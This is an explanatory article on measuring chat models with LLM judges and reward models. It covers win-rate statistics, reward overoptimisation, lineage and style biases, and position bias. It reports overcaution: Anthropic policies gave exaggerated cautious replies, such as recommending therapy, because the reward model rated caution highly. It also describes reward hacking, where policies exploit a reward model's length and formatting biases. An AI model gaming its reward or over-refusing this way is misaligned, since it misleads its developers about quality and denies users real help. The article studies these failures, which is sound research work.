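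The smaller lead is harder to distinguish from chance. The standard error of a win rate w measured on n prompts is √(w(1 − w)/n). A judge that always matched the human verdict would need about 100 prompts for the expected lead to equal two standard errors, while this judge needs about 1,500. At Lambert's prices, 1,500 verdicts from an LLM judge would cost less than $15, while 100 human comparisons would cost at least $100. Automatic evaluation can therefore cost less than human evaluation even when the evaluator is much less accurate than a person.

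The judge's error rate can vary from prompt to prompt, and in practice it is higher on close pairs. But on average, the judge has to be wrong as often when people prefer A as when they prefer B.

### Why more prompts don't remove an offset

Now suppose that the judge is slightly biased toward B's style. It picks B on 42% of the prompts where people prefer A, and A on 32% of those where people prefer B. A's observed win rate is then 0.60 × 0.58 + 0.40 × 0.32, or 47.6%, so the judge ranks the worse model first, even though its accuracy has fallen only from 63% to 62%.

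The uneven errors lower A's win rate by 5 points, however many prompts the team uses. The ranges below extend two standard errors on either side of the expected result.

| Prompts | A's win rate with even errors | A's win rate with a 5-point offset toward B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.6% to 62.6% | 37.6% to 57.6% |
| 1,500 | 50.0% to 55.2% | 45.0% to 50.2% |
| 10,000 | 51.6% to 53.6% | 46.6% to 48.6% |
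| 100,000 | 52.3% to 52.9% | 47.3% to 47.9% |

With 100 prompts, the team can't tell which model is better under either judge. With 100,000, it can be very confident in its choice, but it will choose the worse model if it uses the second judge.

Random errors also shrink the better model's lead, so a smaller offset can reverse the ranking. With an average error rate of 37%, any offset above 2.6 points reverses this ranking, while at 10% the offset would have to exceed 8 points.

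In tests by Frick and colleagues, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B picked the visitors' choice only 56.6% of the time, but its ranking of the 20 chat models had a correlation of 0.95 with the visitors' ranking. A simple rule that always picks the longer answer matched the visitors' choice more often (59.8%), yet its ranking had a correlation of only 0.34. The reward model's errors seem to have largely cancelled out across the chat models, while the rule's errors consistently favored those that write long answers.

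Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue in *JuStRank* that tests of judges should measure how errors are spread across models as well as how many there are. They had 48 judges rank 63 chat systems and found that some reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked them about as well as much larger LLM judges.

von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a way to measure uneven errors. They take one model's wins minus its losses according to the automatic judge, subtract the same figure according to people, and divide by the number of errors. If people split 300 comparisons into 100 wins, 100 ties and 100 losses, and the judge turns ten of the losses into wins, the margin rises from 0 to 20. Dividing by ten errors gives a score of 2, the maximum. If the judge also turns ten wins into losses, the score is 0, although it has made twice as many errors.

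Ties can complicate this measure. In one example from von Däniken and colleagues, people preferred one translation system on 24.1% of texts and the other on 18.6%, while an automatic metric split them 57.5% to 42.2%. The team describes the wider margin as an exaggeration of the first system's lead, but most of the apparent exaggeration comes from how the metric handles ties. People rated most of the texts as ties, while the metric produced almost no ties. Without ties, the first system's win rate is 56% according to people and 58% according to the metric.

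The usual tests of accuracy and calibration can miss an offset between two models because they pool answers from many models or use answers from only one. A reward model that overrates one model's answers in some pairs and underrates them in others can look well calibrated on average. To find the offset, a developer needs human verdicts on answers from both models, and has to count the reward model's errors separately for prompts where people preferred the first model's answer and prompts where they preferred the second's.

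## Why does training against a reward model inflate its scores?

A reward model's score depends partly on how good an answer is and partly on the reward model's errors. Training to raise the score teaches the policy to write better answers, but also to write the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates, so its score rises faster than its quality. If training continues long enough, quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

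The larger reward model in OpenAI's summarisation project (Stiennon et al.) undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. Other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against this reward model can therefore raise its score by writing more. The trained policies did write longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their win rates against the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points. Some of the extra length may have been useful, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

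### Selection alone inflates scores

Choosing the highest-scoring version of a model inflates its score even if nobody trains on that score. Suppose a team tests ten equally good versions and measures each win rate with a standard error of 2 points, which takes about 625 prompts. Some versions will score too high by luck, and the team will pick the luckiest. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version will look about 3 points better than it is.

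The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a multiplier of 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, or 2.1 and 3.5 points in this example. The calculation assumes independent errors. If the team scores every candidate on the same prompts, the candidates share some of the error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one wins.

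When the variants really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality varies between variants with standard deviation s, and the errors have standard deviation e, the real share of the winner's lead over the average variant is:

real share = s² / (s² + e²)

With s = 1 and e = 2, only a fifth of the top variant's lead in score reflects higher quality. The top scorer of ten variants would score about 3.4 points above the average variant but be only 0.7 points better.

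Hu and Tang measured this inflation in a setting with no biased judge. They had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks with right answers, such as school mathematics. In each round, a model wrote four new instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test questions. When that set had 16 questions, final accuracy on it exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported improvement, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

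Testing on fresh prompts corrects for luck but not for a reward model's biases, such as overrating answers with bulleted lists. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about predictive models in general. In one case it constructs, the model is accurate on past data and the analyst splits the data properly, yet none of the predicted benefit of the best-looking option is real. This happens because the model's errors are concentrated where data are sparse, and optimisation selects options there.

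Training a policy repeats this selection on a much larger scale. The policy writes many thousands of answers, and the algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the effects of any consistent error in the reward model accumulate.

### The 2020 summarisation experiment

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became useless. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references, and the team checked the results against the win rates the reward model predicted.

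With light optimisation, labelers liked the summaries more, as the reward model predicted. With heavier optimisation, the predicted win rate kept rising while the actual win rate levelled off and then fell. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. A developer choosing between these policies by reward score would have picked the most heavily optimised one, even though labelers preferred less optimised ones.

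The same problem was worse with ROUGE, an older metric that measures word overlap. When the team used best-of-N sampling to pick summaries with high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model. A better evaluator lets a developer optimise further before quality declines, but the experiment gives no reason to think the decline disappears.

### Where true quality peaks

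Locating the peak precisely would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each one. Because the large model could score any answer without human help, they could track "true" quality throughout.

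They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in true quality well:

Best-of-N sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. (This β is unrelated to the size of the KL penalty.) Both constants depend on the reward model and the method.

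Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-N sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain has disappeared at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The reinforcement learning curve is unreliable very close to the starting policy, where its formula implies an infinite slope.

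Best-of-N sampling has a known KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so each distance corresponds to a value of N. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the reward model's own score rises by 1 point per unit of d. Gao and colleagues found that this score rose in a roughly straight line, but not straight enough to predict the score accurately.

| N | KL divergence | Rise in reward score | Rise in true quality | Inflation |
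|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 2.50 |

In this example the score is already inflated at N = 4, long before quality peaks at N = 148, so inflation doesn't require overoptimisation. A developer who stops training exactly at the peak can still have a reward score that overstates the improvement, in this case by a factor of two.

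Gao and colleagues distinguished two causes. The first is random error in the scores, which works like the winning variant's luck described above and follows the same formula for the real share. Under their assumptions, this error makes progress look larger than it is, but true quality still rises whenever the score does. They attributed the fall in quality mainly to the second cause, answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

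Larger reward models and more training data both reduced overoptimisation. The size of the policy mattered less than the team expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence and its scores were inflated by almost the same amount. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the quality reached at a given KL divergence, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

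How the peak depends on the amount of preference data remained unclear until Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a simple rule. If M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

While K is smaller than log M, moving further from the starting policy can still improve quality. Beyond that, the labels don't contain enough information to support further gains, and extra optimisation risks raising only the score. The achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, so to raise it by about 41%, a developer would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1 million.

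Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by treating a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and training smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, so the rule's exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The team selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and hasn't yet tested the rule on human preferences or on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

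Both sets of experiments treat a large reward model's scores as the truth and measure how far a small reward model departs from them. They don't measure any difference between the large model's scores and what people want, so inflation relative to human preferences could be worse.

### Anthropic's split-data test

A developer who can't afford more human labels can check for overoptimisation by holding back some preference data. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022 by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy to raise the first model's scores and used the second only to score the same answers. Both scores should rise together if the answers are really improving, but the first model's score should rise faster if the policy is exploiting errors peculiar to that model.

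The team ran the test with seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. The team subtracted each reward model's average score on a shared set of answers so that the scores had a common zero.

The two judges' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the training judge gave the policy a higher average score than the reference judge did. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest. The 150,000 figure comes from these runs, in which answers were at most 32 word fragments long, and isn't a safe limit for other projects.

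The reference judge is itself a reward model, and Bai and colleagues called the test inconclusive because both reward models might fail in the same way. For their final models, they therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare versions saved at different points in training. They converted these choices into Elo ratings, where a 1-point difference in reward score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. By the crowdworkers' choices, the models improved considerably during training, but much less than the reward model predicted.

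A difference in prompts explained a significant part of that gap, rather than the policy exploiting the reward model. During training, the policy added one answer to a conversation that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the two versions they were comparing. When the team had the reward model score those whole conversations, its predictions came much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings. Reward scores may also overstate people's preferences when small gains add up across versions. If version C beats B by 2 points and B beats A by 2, people may not prefer C to A as strongly as a 4-point gap implies.

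Anthropic also saw overoptimisation in the answers. Some earlier policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The reward model gave cautious replies high harmlessness scores, and the policies learned to be cautious because this was easier than learning to be helpful.

### Why a second reward model can miss the problem

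Two reward models trained on different halves of a dataset still have a lot in common. The same crowdworkers labelled both halves under the same instructions, and the answers came from the same chat models. If the crowdworkers tend to overrate confident answers, both reward models will learn to do so. The reward models may also share a base model, and so have the same gaps in knowledge and generalize to unfamiliar text in the same ways.

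Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated the effect of the base model. At each of three sizes, they trained from scratch five base models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each base model, again changing only the seed. At each size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data.

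The differences appeared under optimisation, when one reward model picked the best of several answers and the others scored its picks. Reward models built from the same base model as the first scored the picks higher than those built from a different one. Sharing a base model therefore led a second reward model to give higher scores to answers that the first had overrated. In the summarisation and assistant tasks, two reward models with different base models disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

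Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's test may have understated the problem, because both of its reward models came from base models trained on the same text. In their own experiments, they evaluated policies first with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, then with Google's PaLM 2, a general language model that hadn't seen those data. With PaLM 2 as the judge, they found more cases in which further training made answers worse.

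One remedy is to train against the average score of several reward models, so that one model's error counts for less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reported encouraging results with labels from a simulated judge. Eisenstein and colleagues found a smaller benefit with human labels. In best-of-N summarisation, single reward models produced an average win rate of 85.3% over the starting policy. Five reward models with a shared base model raised it to 87.3%, and five with different base models raised it to 90%.

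But no ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the five-model ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries also doubled in length. According to the mathematical analysis in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), adding reward models averages out their independent errors, but the resulting policy converges on whatever the average reward model favours, including any bias they share.

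A similar problem occurs in machine translation, where developers often have a model write many translations of a sentence, choose one with an automatic metric, and then report its quality with the same metric. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this metric interference. When they used the metric COMET to choose among 20 English-to-Chinese translations, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 44.5 to 40.2. BLEU is a crude measure, so its fall alone doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But in a comparison with human ratings, COMET also overrated a system that had used it to choose translations. Using a different metric for the final report didn't fully solve the problem. Choosing with BLEURT, which is highly correlated with COMET, also inflated COMET's scores, though less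 strongly.

These findings make it less reassuring that the scores from Meta's general reward model didn't diverge from the main ones. The general model was trained on the choices of public annotators, who could easily share a taste with Meta's annotators for longer or more neatly formatted answers. If Meta also built it from a Llama 2 base model, the two reward models could have shared errors that came from the base model. Divergence would have been good evidence of overoptimisation, but its absence shows only that the policy hadn't noticeably exploited errors that the general model could detect.

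### Does refreshing the reward model prevent divergence?

Touvron and colleagues guessed that frequent updates to the reward models had prevented divergence. Updates should help because when a policy starts producing a kind of answer that the reward model overrates, annotators see examples in the next batch, and the next reward model can learn to score such answers lower.

Anthropic used a similar method, updating its reward models and policies roughly every week. To check that the benefit didn't come simply from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each. One used only comparisons of answers from early models, and the other used an even mixture of comparisons from early, intermediate and recent models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

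The formula from Gao and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much refreshing the reward model should help. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, true quality should rise by an extra βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same in every round. Refreshing would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the inflation from random error, because each new reward model has random errors of its own.

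Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested refreshing the reward model over four rounds. In each round, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled new answers in place of people. The team trained small reward models on those labels and used them to train a policy with 410 million parameters. The gap between the small models' scores and the simulated truth narrowed from round to round. Heavy optimisation pushed true quality below its starting level in the first round, but not in later rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth whichever method the team used.

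Refreshing the reward model worked best when the team trained each new one on all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy from its original supervised version. When they instead continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round. It never recovered, even with a better reward model, because it had already lost much of the variety in its answers.

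Meta's explanation is therefore plausible, but refreshing the reward model probably limited the inflation rather than preventing it. Meta added new labels to its existing data, which was the better choice in the simulation. But its models were far larger than those of Wolf and colleagues, and its labels came from people, so the remaining gap could be quite different in size. New labels also can't correct the annotators' own biases, since each batch repeats them.

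Refreshing the reward models with new labels also couldn't do much to improve Meta's comparison with ChatGPT. The new labels compared Llama 2-Chat's answers only with each other, so they couldn't show whether the reward models scored all of them too high relative to ChatGPT's.

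## Does a reward model favour relatives of its own base model?

Yes, though the effect of the base model alone seems small. A reward model ranks answers from its own base model, or from that model's close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. Unlike overoptimisation, this bias can arise even if the chat model was never trained on the reward model's scores.

A reward model may favour a chat model for three reasons. The two may share a base model, which gives them the same initial knowledge and tendencies. They may share preference data, for example if the reward model was trained on comparisons that include the chat model's answers. Or the chat model may write in a style that the reward model overrates, even if the two have no common origin. Llama 2-Chat and Meta's reward models had the same base and much of the same data, so they probably share a style too. The three effects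 still need to be measured separately, because they differ in size and need different remedies.

### A shared base model

Malik and colleagues tested for this bias in an appendix to RewardBench 2. They took 977 general chat prompts, collected answers from eight models, and scored them with reward models built on three language model families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, and Tulu, which the Allen Institute for AI builds on Llama. Reward models use different scales, so the team converted each one's scores on a prompt into ranks from first to eighth, then averaged the ranks across prompts.

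The team didn't need to know how good the answers were, because every reward model ranked the same ones. Suppose Qwen's answers have an average rank of 3 with Qwen-based reward models and 3.5 with Llama-based ones. If Qwen's answers are excellent, they rank higher with both groups, so the half-place difference between the groups must come from the reward models.

Each group favoured its own family. The bias was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the team compared only reward models trained on the same preference data. Tulu-based reward models also ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based ones did, although both groups descend from the same pretrained Llama model. Both pretraining and later fine-tuning therefore seem to contribute to the bias.

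The comparison doesn't show whether Qwen-based reward models overrate Qwen's answers or the others underrate them. Part of the lean could reflect skill. Malik and colleagues found that Qwen-based reward models were unusually good at judging mathematics, which Qwen's chat models are also good at, so these reward models may recognise correct answers from Qwen that others miss. Separating skill from bias would require human verdicts on the same answers. The ranks also don't show how many points the lean would add to a win rate.

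### What a reward model inherits

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in more detail what a reward model inherits from its base model. They studied ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. For each version, they had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer.

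The team summarised the results using a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models and none for the Gemma-based ones.

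The same difference appeared in the language models themselves, both before and after instruction tuning. To compare two language models, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between them as a reward. If p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it, then log q − log p shows how strongly a reward would have to favour that word to turn Gemma into Llama. This difference can be huge for junk fragments that neither model would ever write, so the team weighted it by the average probability:

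score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

For example, if Gemma gives "Freedom" a 5% probability and Llama gives it 60%, the score is 0.81. A fragment with a probability of one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama has a larger log difference (6.9 against 2.5), but its weighted score is almost zero. When the team compared a small Llama model with a small Gemma model on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first of about 85,500 fragments and "Love" second to last. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

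Preference training weakened these differences without reliably removing them. Christian and colleagues trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped. With another dataset, offsetting the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, which still didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of them. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons may have removed more of what its reward models inherited, but nobody has tested this.

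The study suggests how a reward model could come to favour answers from a chat model built on the same base. The two models inherit similar tendencies, so the reward model may give high scores to the kinds of answer the chat model already tends to write. But the study is about values in very short answers and doesn't test for this bias.

### Why developers match lineages anyway

A reward model from the policy's own lineage can be much better for training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on a Tulu chat model that averaged 54.1 across nine benchmarks beforehand. The table groups their reward models by base model and preference data, leaving out three deliberately poor ones. The best-of-16 column gives the average benchmark score when the reward model only chose among answers from the Tulu model before PPO.

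| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu data, alone or with Skywork data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu | Skywork data only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu data, alone or with Skywork data | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were the best at judging answers and at choosing among Tulu's, but PPO against them barely improved the policy. Changing the preference data also reduced the gains from PPO, but by less. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so reward models trained only on Skywork data scored answers to less familiar prompts. These comparisons involve only three Llama-based reward models and two trained on Skywork data alone, but the gap after PPO persisted when the team changed the KL penalty.

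Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. This is sensible for training, and Meta likewise starts its reward models from its chat model. But the resulting reward model is a poor choice for comparing the policy with a competitor's model, because it shares a base model only with the policy.

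### Shared preference data

Malik and colleagues found that preference data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data ranked Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. The Tulu data included answers from an early Tulu chat model, and the Allen Institute had used the same data to train a later one. The reward models trained on Tulu's data and the later chat model had therefore learned from the same preferences, including any quirks in them.

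If one chat model wrote most of the preferred answers in a dataset and another wrote most of the rejected ones, a reward model can reduce its training loss by rewarding habits of the first model that have nothing to do with quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets in which a single pair of models supplied the answers. For the Qwen and Gemma pairs, length alone made it easy to tell which model had written an answer. Answers from an Olmo 2 pair differed little in length, but a simple classifier could still tell the two models apart by their style. These experiments trained chat models directly on the preferences, but a reward model could learn the same shortcut.

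A small amount of data can create such a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every answer containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred the version of an answer with a list 51% of the time, close to neutral. They then added comparisons in which only the preferred answer had a list. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for lists rose to 77.5%. The same share of comparisons favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

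Meta's own comparisons carried less of this risk. Llama 2-Chat wrote both answers in each pair, so the reward models couldn't lower their loss on these pairs just by recognising its writing.

### Shared style

A reward model can also overrate a chat model's style when the two have no base model or data in common. Length is the oldest known example. In 2020, OpenAI's summarisation reward model undervalued edits that shortened a summary. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that differences in length explained about a third of their larger RLHF model's advantage over supervised training. Any chat model that wrote longer summaries would have benefited from this bias, whatever its origin.

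In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or technical jargon. They tested four reward models and three LLM judges, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1%.

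The higher figure is less worrying, because people liked structure too. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the structure pairs, but on more than half of the pairs testing jargon or vagueness. Across all five features in the study, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. A developer therefore has to compare a reward model's preference for a feature with people's before calling it bias.

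The bias probably came partly from the training data. All four reward models had learned from Skywork's dataset. In a sample of it, when only one answer used jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have learned a stronger preference for jargon from this weak pattern.

Reward models with similar bases can respond very differently to the same formatting. Zhang and colleagues removed a feature from answers that contained it, then measured how often each reward model preferred the original. The table shows the results for three reward models, all built on Llama 3 8B, with ties counted as half a win.

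| Feature | ArmoRM | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 98% | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 50.5% | 68.5% | 84% |
| Emojis | 55% | 15% | 28% |
| Links | 27% | 64.5% | 62% |

These preferences can bias a reward model for or against a whole family of models. Gemma models use more emojis than Llama or Mistral models, for example, so FsfairX's low scores for emojis would tend to count against Gemma. Such biases are also hard to correct. OffsetBias's developers retrained FsfairX on data designed to remove several biases, but the resulting model had a stronger preference for lists.

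Attempts to correct length bias have had mixed results too. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, paired wrong answers to school mathematics questions with correct answers that were either short or padded to nearly three times the length. Padding made the correct answer more likely to outscore the wrong one with an older reward model, but less likely with several newer ones. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Wordiness could therefore raise a chat model's score with one reward model and lower it with another.

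Correcting one feature at a time may also redirect optimisation toward other biases, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues. *BiasReducer* (2026) instead learns which attributes a reward model is sensitive to and adjusts those that most affect its scores on a given dataset. One version raised results on three benchmarks by 6.9 to 18 percentage points, averaged over five reward models.

Some parts of a model's style are too subtle to list, so Fein and colleagues measured style by how predictable an answer was to one language model compared with nine others. An answer that Qwen finds much more predictable than the other models do probably reads like Qwen's writing. The team then checked whether this measure correlated with the scores five reward models gave to 4,800 answers.

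The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was only about 0.1. But each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of some language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in its rankings. Fein and colleagues warn that a policy may receive inflated rewards if its reward model favours the style of their shared base. They also suggest that a familiar style might partly explain why PPO works better within a lineage. But the scores aren't necessarily wrong, since answers typical of a strong model may also be better.

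### Comparing reward scores with public votes

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used human votes to measure how far reward models overrate particular chat models. They used five reward models to score 24 chat models' answers to 805 questions, then compared each chat model's average score with its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena. The two were strongly correlated for every reward model, but some chat models scored far higher than expected from their ratings. The clearest case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B with extra training on preferences, which some reward models scored above much stronger models.

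Zhu and colleagues measure the error with what they call the Mismatch Degree. They first use the Elo ratings to calculate P, the share of comparisons that chat model O should win against a reference model R:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

They then calculate P̂, the win rate that the reward model implies, by averaging σ(score of O's answer − score of R's answer) over the prompts. The mismatch is:

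Mismatch Degree = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P)

The denominator is the largest error possible for that pair, so the mismatch ranges from 0 to 1. For example, Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO was rated 56 Elo points below OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and should have won 42% of the time. A reward model from Skywork gave it a win rate of about 79%. That is an error of about 37 points out of a possible 58, for a mismatch of 0.639. The other four reward models had mismatches from 0.162 to 0.554 on the same pair.

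The Skywork reward model is built on Llama 3.1 8B, so its results for other chat models help separate the effect of a shared base from the effect of preference tuning. Each mismatch below comes from a comparison with GPT-4o mini.

| Chat model | Same family as the reward model's base? | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | No | 0.639 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | No | 0.225 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | No | 0.155 |
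| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | No | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Yes | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 0.032 |

The two Llama models were the reward model's closest relatives, but they had the smallest mismatches. A Gemma model had the largest, mostly because of its extra preference training, since the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it had a mismatch of only 0.155. When Zhu and colleagues scored 228 models, many other small preference-tuned models also ranked near the top. The team suspects that common training methods or shared datasets are responsible, but hasn't tested which.

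Obvious formatting explains only part of the bias. In the pairs that Zhu and colleagues used for retraining, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the answers the Skywork model preferred as in those it rejected. But they appeared only about 500 times in roughly 40,000 answers, too rarely to produce a 79% win rate. FsfairX tends to give lower scores to answers with emojis, yet it also overrated Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, with a mismatch of 0.554.

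These results also matter for developers who only compare versions of their own model. A bias toward the base model that the versions share should largely cancel out, but the mismatch was still 0.582 when the Skywork model compared Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO with the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it. Preference training can change a model's style enough for a reward model to overrate one version much more than another.

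Zhu and colleagues correct the error by adding a fixed offset Δ to the overrated model's scores, chosen so that the average of σ(score of O's answer + Δ − score of R's answer) equals P. In the invented example, if the gap between the two scores were the same on every prompt, an 80% win rate would imply a gap of 1.39 points and a 43% win rate a gap of −0.28, so the offset would be −1.67. The team used the corrected scores to relabel answers to 20,000 prompts, then retrained the reward model on the new labels. This reduced the Skywork model's mismatch from 0.639 to 0.03 and moved its win rates for two chat models not used in the correction closer to those implied by Elo. Retraining on about 55,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena left a much larger mismatch of 0.459.

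A single offset is a rough correction because the size of the error depends on the task. The mismatch for the same pair ranged from 0.322 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.894 on factual questions. The method also treats voters' preferences as the truth, and Zhang and colleagues found that Arena voters tend to choose longer answers with more lists and bold text. The main obstacle for a developer choosing between unreleased versions is that the offset depends on each version's Elo rating, which does not exist until people have voted on that version's answers.

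## What does randomising the order of the answers fix?

An LLM judge that compares two answers in one prompt may favour one because of where it appears, which researchers call position bias. Randomising the order, as Meta did with GPT-4, stops this bias from favouring either model. But the judge still decides some comparisons by position, which adds random error and pulls the win rate toward 50%. Randomising also has no effect on a preference for a model's style or lineage, because the judge can recognise and prefer that model's answers in either position.

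### Early evidence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed how much the order of the answers could matter. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 each compare answers to 80 questions from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA. The prompt told both judges not to let the order affect them. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B won on 2 questions when its answer came first and 66 when it came second. GPT-4 favoured the first answer instead, and Vicuna-13B won on 41 questions when its answer came first and 19 when it came second.

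Across both orders, Vicuna-13B won 42.5% of the comparisons with ChatGPT as the judge and 37.5% with GPT-4. The two judges gave fairly similar results once each model's answers appeared equally often in each position.

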